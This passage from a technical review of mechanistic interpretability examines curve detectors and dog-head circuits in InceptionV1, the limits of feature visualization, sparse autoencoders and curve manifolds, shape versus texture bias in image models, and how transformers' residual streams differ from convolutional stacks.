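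The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature that a person can barely see sometimes moved the response by several standard deviations. The researchers called the curve detectors fragile and found the same problem as early as the Gabor neurons of conv2d1. They had varied only two properties, so someone who could alter every pixel could probably disturb the neuron much more. The term "curve detector" therefore describes well how 3b:379 responds across many similar images, but it doesn't reliably predict the response to a single image.

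For the joint tuning test, the researchers rotated photographs that activate one of the ten detectors. As the angle moved away from that detector's orientation, its response fell along a bell-shaped curve while the next detector's response rose. Olah and colleagues say the ten cover all 360 degrees, which is only roughly true because of the two large gaps between them.

### The reliability of feature visualization

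Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation. For the curve detectors, this always produced a curve, even when the researchers also optimised for variety among the images. Olah and colleagues call the combination of an optimised image and dataset examples "already quite a strong argument" about what a neuron detects.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first showed that someone with access to a network can make its optimised images show anything. They added a unit to InceptionV1 that responds to feathers in photographs, but whose optimised image shows a donut. The unit receives signals from the network's existing feather and donut units. A small classifier distinguishes photographs from optimised images, and blocks the donut signal for photographs and the feather signal for optimised images.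 By copying this circuit, they shuffled the optimised images of the whole last layer, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also made a unit's optimised image show the Mona Lisa.

Nobody tampered with the curve detectors in this way, so another test by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant. It used the unmodified InceptionV1, in which each unit of the last layer stands for one category of object. They fed each of these units' optimised images back into the network and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same category. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and two photographs of different categories score 0. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity increased only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations from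 an optimised image of a cat were therefore no more similar to those from photographs of cats than the activations from photographs of aeroplanes were.

An ideal feature visualization would reveal a neuron's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them. Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a neuron's response from this information alone is guaranteed to do better than always guessing the midpoint of the two activations. Suppose a neuron scores 10 on a perfect arch and 0 on a blank image. It could score 9 or 1 on a photograph of a wheel, and we couldn't work out which from the two extremes. To do better, we would need to know more about the function the neuron computes.

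These results are a serious problem for naming late neurons from their optimised images, but they weaken the case for curve detectors less. The test on InceptionV1 examined units in the last layer, while the curve detectors are in mixed3b, much closer to the pixels. The drawn curves also produced a wide range of responses, including weak ones, which the extremes leave out. The weights into the curve detectors give more information about the function they compute, although the researchers named the neurons in mixed3a partly from optimised images. The hand-written circuit avoids this problem because the researchers judged it by its responses to drawn curves.

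Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore rather than confirm, and always combining it with other methods. Later work on InceptionV1 fits this advice. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) found that optimised images for features in the mixed4 layers were often too abstract to interpret easily, but agreed with the dataset examples more often than not.

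### Features spread over several neurons

The curve detectors are unusually specific to one feature. Many other neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether those images shared some subtle property and found none. Images optimised to activate the neuron showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

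Olah and colleagues also found a place where superposition begins. In mixed4c, one neuron cleanly detects cars. The next layer has no equivalent neuron and instead spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They think this saves neurons for more important uses.

Suppose a network has two neurons, and cats produce the activations (1, 0), cars (0, 1) and dogs (0.7, 0.7). A cat and a car together would produce (1, 1), which the network could mistake for a strong dog signal. But if cats and cars never appear together, equal activations always mean a dog, so two neurons can hold three features that can still be told apart.

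A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for such directions. It describes the list of activations $x$ in a layer as

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises errors in the description and, in the most common version, the sum of the activities $f_i(x)$. In the example, describing a dog as 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a car costs 1.4. If the SAE learns a direction of length 1 that points midway between the two neurons, the same dog costs only 0.99. The penalty therefore favours a separate dog feature if dogs are common enough in the data.

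In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers. The SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b had eight times as many features as the layers had neurons. Some of the features helped explain neurons that had been hard to interpret. One neuron in conv2d1 that researchers had been unable to categorise contributed to detectors of brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly to fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur.

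Gorton tested the curve features with the same kind of drawn curves that the original researchers had used. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations between the ones those neurons detect. So many of the missing curve detectors were already in the model, spread over several neurons.

Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, number 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it into three features. Two detect one curve each, and the third still detects both. She suspected that the double feature was an error in the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened. This suggests that the neuron combines two separate features, although a stronger penalty could also split a single real feature.

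Gorton called the paper an early report and presented examples instead of a systematic evaluation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports a more systematic test on vision transformers, a different kind of image network that uses attention. The researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated neurons and SAE features without knowing which were which. In every layer, both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. This supports the usual defence of the meaning claim, that a confusing neuron may be the wrong unit to study.

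To study composition, researchers can calculate the connection between two features by combining the weights between all the neurons that carry them, which avoids the confusion of polysemantic neurons. But the features may be spread more widely than expected. Gorton had trained her SAEs for mixed3a and mixed3b on only one branch each, so only on neurons with one filter size, assuming that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter. When she later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, some features had as much as 80% of their positive weight on the neurons with 5-by-5 filters, others had almost none, and many were spread across branches.

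Curve features were among the most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch, so the earlier results on curves still hold. For features that are more spread out, studying one branch misses some of the neurons that make up the feature. Bozoukov trained SAEs on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e and found that features were partly concentrated in a similar way. In mixed4d, neurons with 5-by-5 filters typically accounted for 40% to 60% of a feature for an animal part, while colour features depended heavily on neurons with 1-by-1 filters.

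### One continuous curve feature

The new curve detectors make it unclear how many there are in total. If a method can keep finding another detector with an orientation between those of two known ones, the number may depend on the method, and the network may represent orientation continuously.

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, tried a method that takes rotation into account. She showed InceptionV1 each image in 32 versions, at 16 angles and with a mirror image of each. She then trained a network similar to an SAE to predict the mixed3b activations for all 32 versions from those for the original. When plotted, the resulting features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had sorted by hand, including some families that might have been only categories of convenience. The method also measured each feature's symmetry, and found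 that a curve feature matched itself only after a rotation of 360 degrees, while a line feature did so after 180. Gorton mentioned earlier evidence that the curve features form a manifold but did not test this.

In June 2026, Fel and colleagues tested it with a different kind of dictionary. Each entry is a block of several directions instead of one, so the description becomes

$$x\approx\sum_{g\in S} z_g D_g$$

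Here $S$ is the small set of active blocks, $D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ lists the coordinates of a position within the block. The method limits the number of active blocks but not the number of directions each one uses. An ordinary SAE penalizes every active direction, so the penalty is lower when many separate features cover a continuous curve, each covering a short stretch. Fel and colleagues therefore expect an SAE to break up a manifold even if the network represents it as a whole.

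In InceptionV1, they found a single block of 16 dimensions that responds to curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through 360 degrees, the block's output moved around a closed loop and returned to where it started. They broke this loop down into Fourier harmonics, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. With $\theta$ as the orientation of the curve, and leaving out the average, the output is

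$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega=1,2,\dots}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

where $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed vectors. The wave with $\omega=1$ repeats once per turn and distinguishes all orientations. The wave with $\omega=2$ is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, and the wave with $\omega=3$ repeats every 120 degrees.

| Share of variance | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
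|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own response to curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The curve block | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |
| Control: ω = 1 plus random noise | 65.6% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The first three harmonics account for 89% of the block's variance. Any repeating signal can be written as a sum of waves, so the harmonics could have come from noise or from the method. As a control, Fel and colleagues replaced everything except the ω = 1 wave with noise of the same strength and passed the result through the same block. The higher harmonics almost vanished, so they must come from the network.

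The harmonics also show how separate neurons could sample one continuous feature. If a detector's output were just $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is now the angle between the curve and the detector's preferred orientation, it would be positive up to 90 degrees away on either side, which is much too broad. A detector that applies ReLU to $\cos\theta+\cos 2\theta+\cos 3\theta-0.1$ fires only within about 44 degrees of its preferred orientation. Shifting the waves gives the same detector at any other angle. On this reading, the ten neurons and Gorton's additional features are samples from different points around a single loop.

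There are reasons for caution. Fel and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data containing known circles, spheres and other shapes. It recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for an ordinary SAE, but they had built the data to fit the method's assumptions. Their analysis of InceptionV1 statistically describes the network's responses to drawn curves, but does not test whether later layers use the loop as a single feature. An SAE's separate features may be a side effect of the SAE, but the ten neurons are part of the network. Each has its own ReLU and weights into the next layer, so a manifold can add to the description in terms of neurons but cannot replace it.

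The main change to the meaning claim is in what counts as one feature. The network still represents something a person can name, the orientation of a curve, but this is better described as one feature with a continuous value than as ten or more features. Defining a feature as a direction is then too narrow, at least for curves. Features that need more than one direction may be common in image models. In DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available.

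The evidence for composition still holds, because the weights between the early and full curve detectors are unchanged and the hand-written circuit still works. A manifold would also explain why the weights look like rotated copies of each other, since the network would be doing the same thing at every point on the loop. But Fel and colleagues did not trace how an earlier manifold produces the curve manifold they studied. That step would be needed to describe how the network builds curves in terms of manifolds instead of individual neurons.

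### Curve detectors in other networks

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 as well as InceptionV1. They also saw some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, so these features are less likely to be peculiar to ImageNet. They called the evidence anecdotal because they had not compared the networks systematically.

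Curve detectors in many networks, including some trained on Places365, share an unexplained preference for short lines sticking out from the curve. Any network that recognises objects has reason to detect curves, so finding curve detectors in several of them is not very surprising. The shared preference has no obvious purpose, so it is somewhat better evidence that the networks build their detectors in similar ways, unless it simply reflects how often real curves have such lines.

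Later studies compared networks on a larger scale. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes a method for finding units that represent the same concept in different vision models, and reports finding them across a diverse set of networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives further examples from pairs in which one model generates images and the other matches images to text. These matches are good evidence that features recur, but they don't show that the networks compute them in the same way.

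Another approach is to train one dictionary on several networks at once. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), some of the resulting concepts were about equally active in all the models, while others were active mostly in some of them. The concepts that mattered most for describing the activations were also the most widely shared, and the top 200 were active in the models together 60% to 80% of the time. They included thin, wiry objects and contrasts between foreground and background.

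A review in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concludes that vision networks trained on similar, difficult tasks broadly match layer by layer, from early to late. It also cites a 2015 finding that separately trained networks can share a low-dimensional space of features while dividing it among their neurons differently. One would expect this if each network had the same continuous curve feature but its neurons sampled it at different angles. A neuron-by-neuron comparison would then underestimate how similar the networks are.

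The largest of these comparisons, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), complicates the idea that simple features are the most universal. It broke down the representations of 162 models into interpretable dimensions and measured how consistently each one recurred. The dimensions specific to particular models captured lower-level visual properties and contributed as much to each model's representation as the shared ones did. But the study examined how models represent objects, so it did not directly test detectors in early layers. Two networks can both detect a low-level property even if it influences one network's representation of an object more than the other's.

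The most informative later evidence about curves comes from the vision transformer study, which repeated the drawn-curve test on SAE features in the second layer of a vision transformer. Each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together they covered the full range. A vision transformer is much less closely related to InceptionV1 than AlexNet or VGG19 is, so this result extends the evidence well beyond the original four networks. The test shows that the responses are similar, but it doesn't show whether the same arrangement of weights produces them.

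## Whether image models assemble objects from shapes

InceptionV1 needs more than curves and circles to recognise an object. According to the hypothesis, its later layers combine shapes into parts and parts into objects, with each part in its proper place, much as a circle detector combines curves. Researchers have found circuits that appear to do this for dogs and cars. But other experiments suggest that image networks recognise objects largely from textures and small patches, and rely little on how the parts fit together.

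### Dog heads and cars

ImageNet includes about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit across four layers that ends in neurons responding to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Over three layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and then both excite the final neurons.

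Suppose a left-facing head produces an activation of 2 in the left pathway and 0 in the right. Each pathway subtracts the other's activation and applies ReLU, which leaves 2 and 0, so a neuron that adds the results outputs 2. If a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts produces 2 in both pathways, the subtraction leaves 2 − 2 = 0 in each, and the neuron outputs 0.

The spatial arrangement of the weights also fits how a dog's parts are arranged. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side. Where the pathways merge, the positive weights extend from the centre in a different direction for each pathway, so that the snouts end up at the same point. The network could have detected dogs more crudely, by checking for eyes, fur and a snout anywhere nearby, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced the more elaborate method. They add that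 parts of heads also influence the final neurons through connections that bypass the two pathways. An image of jumbled dog parts might therefore still activate those neurons.

The car detector in mixed4c has a simpler design, with positive weights from window detectors at the top of its receptive field and from wheel detectors at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over dog detectors, and this superposition makes the feature hard to trace to the network's final output.

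Dogs and cars have parts with familiar names, which makes their circuits easy to recognise. Other objects may consist of parts that nobody would name. *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that explicitly divide an image into objects and parts without being told what the parts should be. In photographs where people had marked the parts, the models found only 2.2% and 1.7% of those parts, although one model's own parts were slightly more useful than whole objects for captioning images and answering questions about them. These models are very different from InceptionV1, but their results show that useful parts need not be the ones people would choose.

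It is also hard to tell whether a neuron detects a whole head. In his 2020 talk, Olah asked whether neuron 409 in mixed4b might instead detect snouts, with a large receptive field, or fur that grows only on heads. He answered with an optimised image that showed a snout, eyes and fur arranged like a head. This is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time, given later doubts about optimised images for neurons in deeper layers.

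In an editing test also included in the talk, removing the detector of right-facing heads with necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. The circuit predicts this kind of specific effect, and the result shows that the network's answers depend on the detector. But Olah's slides give the result in a single line without numbers, so it is unclear how many animals the network got wrong or how well it did on those facing left.

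### The case for texture

In 2018 and 2019, two studies challenged the idea that networks recognise objects by assembling shapes. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network called BagNet that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. They replaced most of the 3-by-3 filters in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with 1-by-1 filters, so that each neuron receives input from a patch of the image at most 33 pixels wide, or 17 or 9 in smaller versions. BagNet calculates how strongly each patch suggests each category, then averages these scores over the whole image. Because the average ignores where the patches are, an image of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

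BagNet's top five guesses included the correct category for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The lower score is about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images in 2012. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 92.9%. The full curve detectors in InceptionV1 respond to an area 91 pixels wide, so BagNet's patches are too small for them, let alone for a detector of large circles. BagNet often relies on incidental clues instead. It recognises the tench, a fish, partly by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

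BagNet shows that a network can classify most of ImageNet without assembling objects, but ordinary networks may work differently. Brendel and Bethge therefore also tested VGG-16, an ordinary convolutional network. They scrambled photographs into textures that kept the local detail but destroyed the overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. They also covered several patches of an image, both separately and together. In VGG-16, when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, the effect of covering them together was close to the sum of their separate effects, as it would be in BagNet. Distant patches interacted more in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks resemble BagNet less.

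Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape and texture against each other directly. They used style transfer, a method that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures, they produced 1,280 conflicting images in 16 categories. People and networks then chose a category for each image. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, and calculated

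$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

To test whether the architecture was responsible, the researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The same architecture can therefore learn to classify by shape, and the preference for texture comes largely from training on ordinary photographs, where texture is usually enough to identify the category.

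### Having a feature and using it

On images with conflicting shape and texture, GoogLeNet, the InceptionV1 architecture in which researchers found circle and dog-head detectors, classified by texture in more than two thirds of the counted cases. This is compatible with the circuits findings, because a network can contain features for shapes and parts and still rely more on texture when the two kinds of evidence conflict.

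Suppose a detector of cat shapes adds 6 to the score for "cat", and each patch of elephant skin adds 0.5 to the score for "elephant". If the image has 20 such patches, "elephant" scores 10 and "cat" scores 6, so the model labels the image an elephant even though the cat-shape detector is fully active. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the patches would show fur, and both shape and texture would raise the score for "cat".

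*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found the middle layers can encode shape even when it does not determine the network's answer. A low shape bias therefore doesn't refute the claim that object features are built from shape features. A readable circuit also doesn't prove that the network needs shapes to classify photographs. Of the evidence from circuits, only the editing test bears directly on the network's answers, and it is unfortunately reported very briefly.

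### Shape bias in later models

Models developed since 2018 often have a much higher shape bias. A vision transformer in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reached 87%. Image generators can also be used as classifiers, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, close to the human average of 96%. Architecture can matter as well as training. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022), a convolutional network with very large filters had a higher shape bias than networks with small ones.

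*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks still mostly followed texture on a new set of images whose texture and shape conflicted, but that language guidance during training shifted them towards shape.

A network's shape bias can rise because it has become worse at recognising textures, even if it is no better at recognising shapes. In *FlexiViT* (2022), for example, vision transformers that divided the image into larger patches had a higher shape bias, mainly because they recognised fewer textures. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023), keeping only the strongest 10% or 20% of a trained network's activations, without further training, raised its shape bias to about the level of the best vision transformers.

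Another problem is that some of the conflicting images are unrecognisable, such as a bear with the texture of clocks (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*). When convolutional networks could choose from all of ImageNet's categories, their first guess matched the shape in only 4% of cases and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither. Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images with clearer shapes and textures, and scored networks by how highly they ranked the correct category. On this test, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly even, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, those that made better use of both shape and texture were also more accurate on ImageNet.

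### Removing one cue at a time

Images with conflicting shape and texture are also an unusual test, because the two normally agree in real objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its global shape, or used a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shapes as well. They removed much of the texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. They tested 20 people and a range of networks on 800 images. The table gives their accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

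| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP vision transformer, trained on images with text | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50's performance dropped most when local shape was removed, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The drop was much smaller when the same architecture was trained with modern methods.

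This result supports claims about detectors of curves and small parts, but it is weak evidence on whether networks assemble whole objects. In an image 224 pixels wide, each piece of the 3-by-3 grid is about 75 pixels wide, large enough to contain an eye or a wheel. The standard network kept 83% of its accuracy with these pieces in the wrong places, and people kept almost all of theirs. Evidently a few large pieces are often enough to identify an object, whether or not the viewer can also use their arrangement.

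Jiang and colleagues objected that the shuffling might simply have done more damage than the smoothing. To compare changes of similar severity, they measured how well a fixed set of hand-designed image statistics separated the categories. They divided the variation between categories by the variation within them to get a ratio $J$, and defined the damage as

$$\text{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

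For example, if a change reduces $J$ from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. They used blur to remove texture and a warping grid to distort shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which again suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

The two studies don't conflict as directly as this suggests, because Jiang and colleagues also disrupted shape in a different way. Warping bends an object but leaves its parts in order, while shuffling separates them. Blur also affects shape as well as texture. In a check of the method, it reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. Whether a network appears to rely more on shape or texture therefore depends considerably on how researchers remove each one. The disagreement also concerns older convolutional networks more than recent models, which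 do well in most of these tests.

### The same pieces in a different order

A more direct test of assembly keeps the pieces and changes only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object in one arrangement and a different object in another, such as a wolf and an elephant. A model scores a point only if it recognises both objects. Random guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1.2% of the time (1 in 81).

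| Model | Both objects recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on labelled images (ViT-B/16) | 23.6% |
| Vision transformer trained on images with text (SigLIP ViT-B/16) | 77.8% |

BagNets do little better than guessing, which confirms that small patches and the joins between pieces are not enough for this task. ResNet-50 scores about three times as high as the best BagNet, so it uses the arrangement to some extent, but it still fails on most pairs. The two vision transformers have the same size and patch width, so their very different scores must come mainly from how they were trained. Their ImageNet accuracies, 76.4% and 75.0%, are too close to predict this gap.

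The anagram results also show a weakness in shape bias as a measure. Training on repainted images, or keeping only the strongest activations, greatly increased networks' shape bias but had little or no effect on their anagram scores. These methods apparently make networks less responsive to texture without making them much better at putting parts together.

Doshi and colleagues then compared the activations for different pairs of images, layer by layer. In EVA-CLIP, another vision transformer trained with text, images made of the same pieces were the most similar pairs in the early layers. Past the midpoint, images of the same object became more similar, and by the last layers they were more alike than images that shared pieces. In ResNet-50, images that shared pieces remained more alike through the final layer. This is evidence that some image models progress from local pieces to whole objects,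 as the order claim predicts, but that a standard convolutional network can classify photographs well without completing that progression. The comparison does not show whether EVA-CLIP combines the pieces through weights as readable as those of the dog-head circuit.

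## What attention, the residual stream and text change

Language models differ from InceptionV1 in how their layers combine, how information moves across the input, and what the input is. Each difference removes something that encouraged or forced InceptionV1 to go from simple features to complex ones. The layered picture could therefore hold for image models but not for language models.

### The equations of a transformer

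In a plain convolutional stack, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Three layers $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ turn an image $y_0$ into

$$y_3=f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$$

A typical language model is a pre-norm transformer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write layer $l$ of such a model as

$$\begin{aligned}a_l&=\text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))\\ \hat h_l&=h_l+a_l\\ m_l&=\text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat h_l))\\ h_{l+1}&=\hat h_l+m_l\end{aligned}$$

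Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer, with one vector for each token. Norm rescales a copy of each vector to a standard size, and "pre-norm" means this happens before each sublayer. The attention block computes $a_l$ from the rescaled copy, and the layer adds $a_l$ to the original stream. The MLP block then computes $m_l$ in the same way, and the layer adds it to the stream.

The stream starts as $h_0$, which holds a learned vector for each token, called its embedding. After the last layer, $L$, the model computes

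$$p=\text{softmax}(\text{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{\text{out}})$$

The matrix $W^{\text{out}}$ turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### Adding instead of replacing

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists, so *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel that directly connects every pair of layers.

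Suppose the residual stream at one token has only two numbers, and ignore the normalisation. A neuron in layer 3 fires on French text and adds (2, 0). A neuron in layer 30 has input weights (1, 0), so it receives 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 from the French neuron, even with 26 layers between them. Elhage and colleagues call this product of output weights and input weights a virtual weight. If layer 10 adds (−2, 0), the first number is back at 0 and the neuron in layer 30 receives 0. They saw hints of such deletion in real models, where some neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights.

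An 80-layer model has 160 sublayers. Each can read the output of every earlier one, which gives 160 × 159 / 2 = 12,720 possible connections, compared with 159 in a plain chain of 160 layers. Researchers traced the curve circuit in InceptionV1 by looking one layer back, but the inputs to a late feature in a language model could come from any earlier sublayer. This makes it harder to find which earlier features a feature is built from, though not necessarily harder to understand how they combine once someone has found them.

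Persistence also complicates the claim about order. A simple feature in layer 40 may be there because layer 2 wrote it and nothing has removed it. A list of the features present at each depth therefore mixes old features with new ones, so a good test of order has to measure what each layer adds. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found that many features span several layers but change direction along the way, so storage doesn't fully explain persistence.

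A later layer can read only the sum of what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that the output of layer 3 is still in the sum at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot separate it out if other layers have written over the same directions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the layers so far contain 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their outputs. Elhage and colleagues conclude that layers must communicate in superposition.

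The individual numbers in the stream also need not correspond to anything meaningful. In InceptionV1, ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Nothing comparable acts on a transformer's stream. If you rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would make the same predictions. To test whether features in the stream are meaningful, researchers first have to find the right directions, for example with a sparse autoencoder. Neurons inside the MLP blocks do have an activation function, but Elhage and colleagues had little success in interpreting them.

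Language models may still build features in layers despite these differences. ResNetV2-50, one of the image networks in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors, adds each block's output to a running total, so addition alone evidently doesn't stop a network from forming these features. But ResNetV2-50 is still convolutional and still shrinks its grid through the network, so it tests only addition, not the other changes. Its residual stream is also more complicated than a transformer's, because residual image networks apply nonlinear functions to the stream itself or whenever a layer reads from it.

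Some recent language models have given up plain addition. In attention residuals, a method from the Kimi team that *Depth Memory* (2026) describes, the input to layer $l$ is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, each other $v_i$ is the output of an earlier layer, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ are positive and add up to 1. The model computes them afresh for each token, so a layer can read mostly from layer 3 and hardly at all from layer 29. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using a cheaper version in a large language model. It adds up the outputs of eight sublayers at a time and lets later sublayers choose among these sums. Another design, in *mHC* (2025), widens the stream and mixes its parts with learned weights. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to models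 with several. Both designs give later layers more freedom over what they read, which takes them even further from a plain chain.

### Many paths of different lengths

Addition also means that data can bypass layers. With two residual blocks, the output is

$$y_2=y_0+f_1(y_0)+f_2\big(y_0+f_1(y_0)\big)$$

In a residual network with two blocks, a signal can skip both, pass through either one alone, or pass through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, proposed seeing a residual network as this collection of paths instead of as one deep sequence. Each transformer layer counts as two blocks, one per sublayer, so a two-layer transformer has 16 paths.

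| Sublayers on the path | Paths through four sublayers | Paths left after removing one sublayer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

Removing a sublayer from a model with a residual stream leaves half of the paths, mostly the short ones. A plain chain of layers has only one path, so removing any layer breaks it.

Veit and colleagues tested this on small photographs in ten categories. Deleting any layer from a plain 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one of the 54 blocks in a 110-layer residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the blocks that shrink the grid, where accuracy fell modestly. Swapping blocks, which puts some late operations before early ones, raised the error only gradually. If each layer built its features from those of the layer before, either change should have ruined the network's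 accuracy.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) also reports that almost all of the training signal in a 54-block network came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of the paths. Retraining the network with a random 23 of its blocks active at each step gave an error of 5.96%, not significantly different from the 6.10% for normal training. In *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), a network only 14 layers deep, but with ten parallel functions in each block, had an error of 6.42%, compared with 6.61% for a 110-layer residual network with the same number of weights.

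The paths interact, though. Suppose one path adds 3 to a block's input and another adds −2. If the block applies ReLU, it outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, whereas applying ReLU to each path separately and adding the results would give 3 + 0 = 3. So the number of paths is a poor measure of how many independent computations a network performs, and a feature may depend on several paths at once.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, explain the same deletion results while keeping the hierarchy. Residual image networks consist of a few stages, and the grid size and number of channels change only between stages. Greff and colleagues propose that the first block of a stage roughly estimates a set of features, and that the other blocks refine the estimate without moving to a new level. Deleting one of the refining blocks leaves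 a slightly worse estimate of the same features, which the next block can still use.

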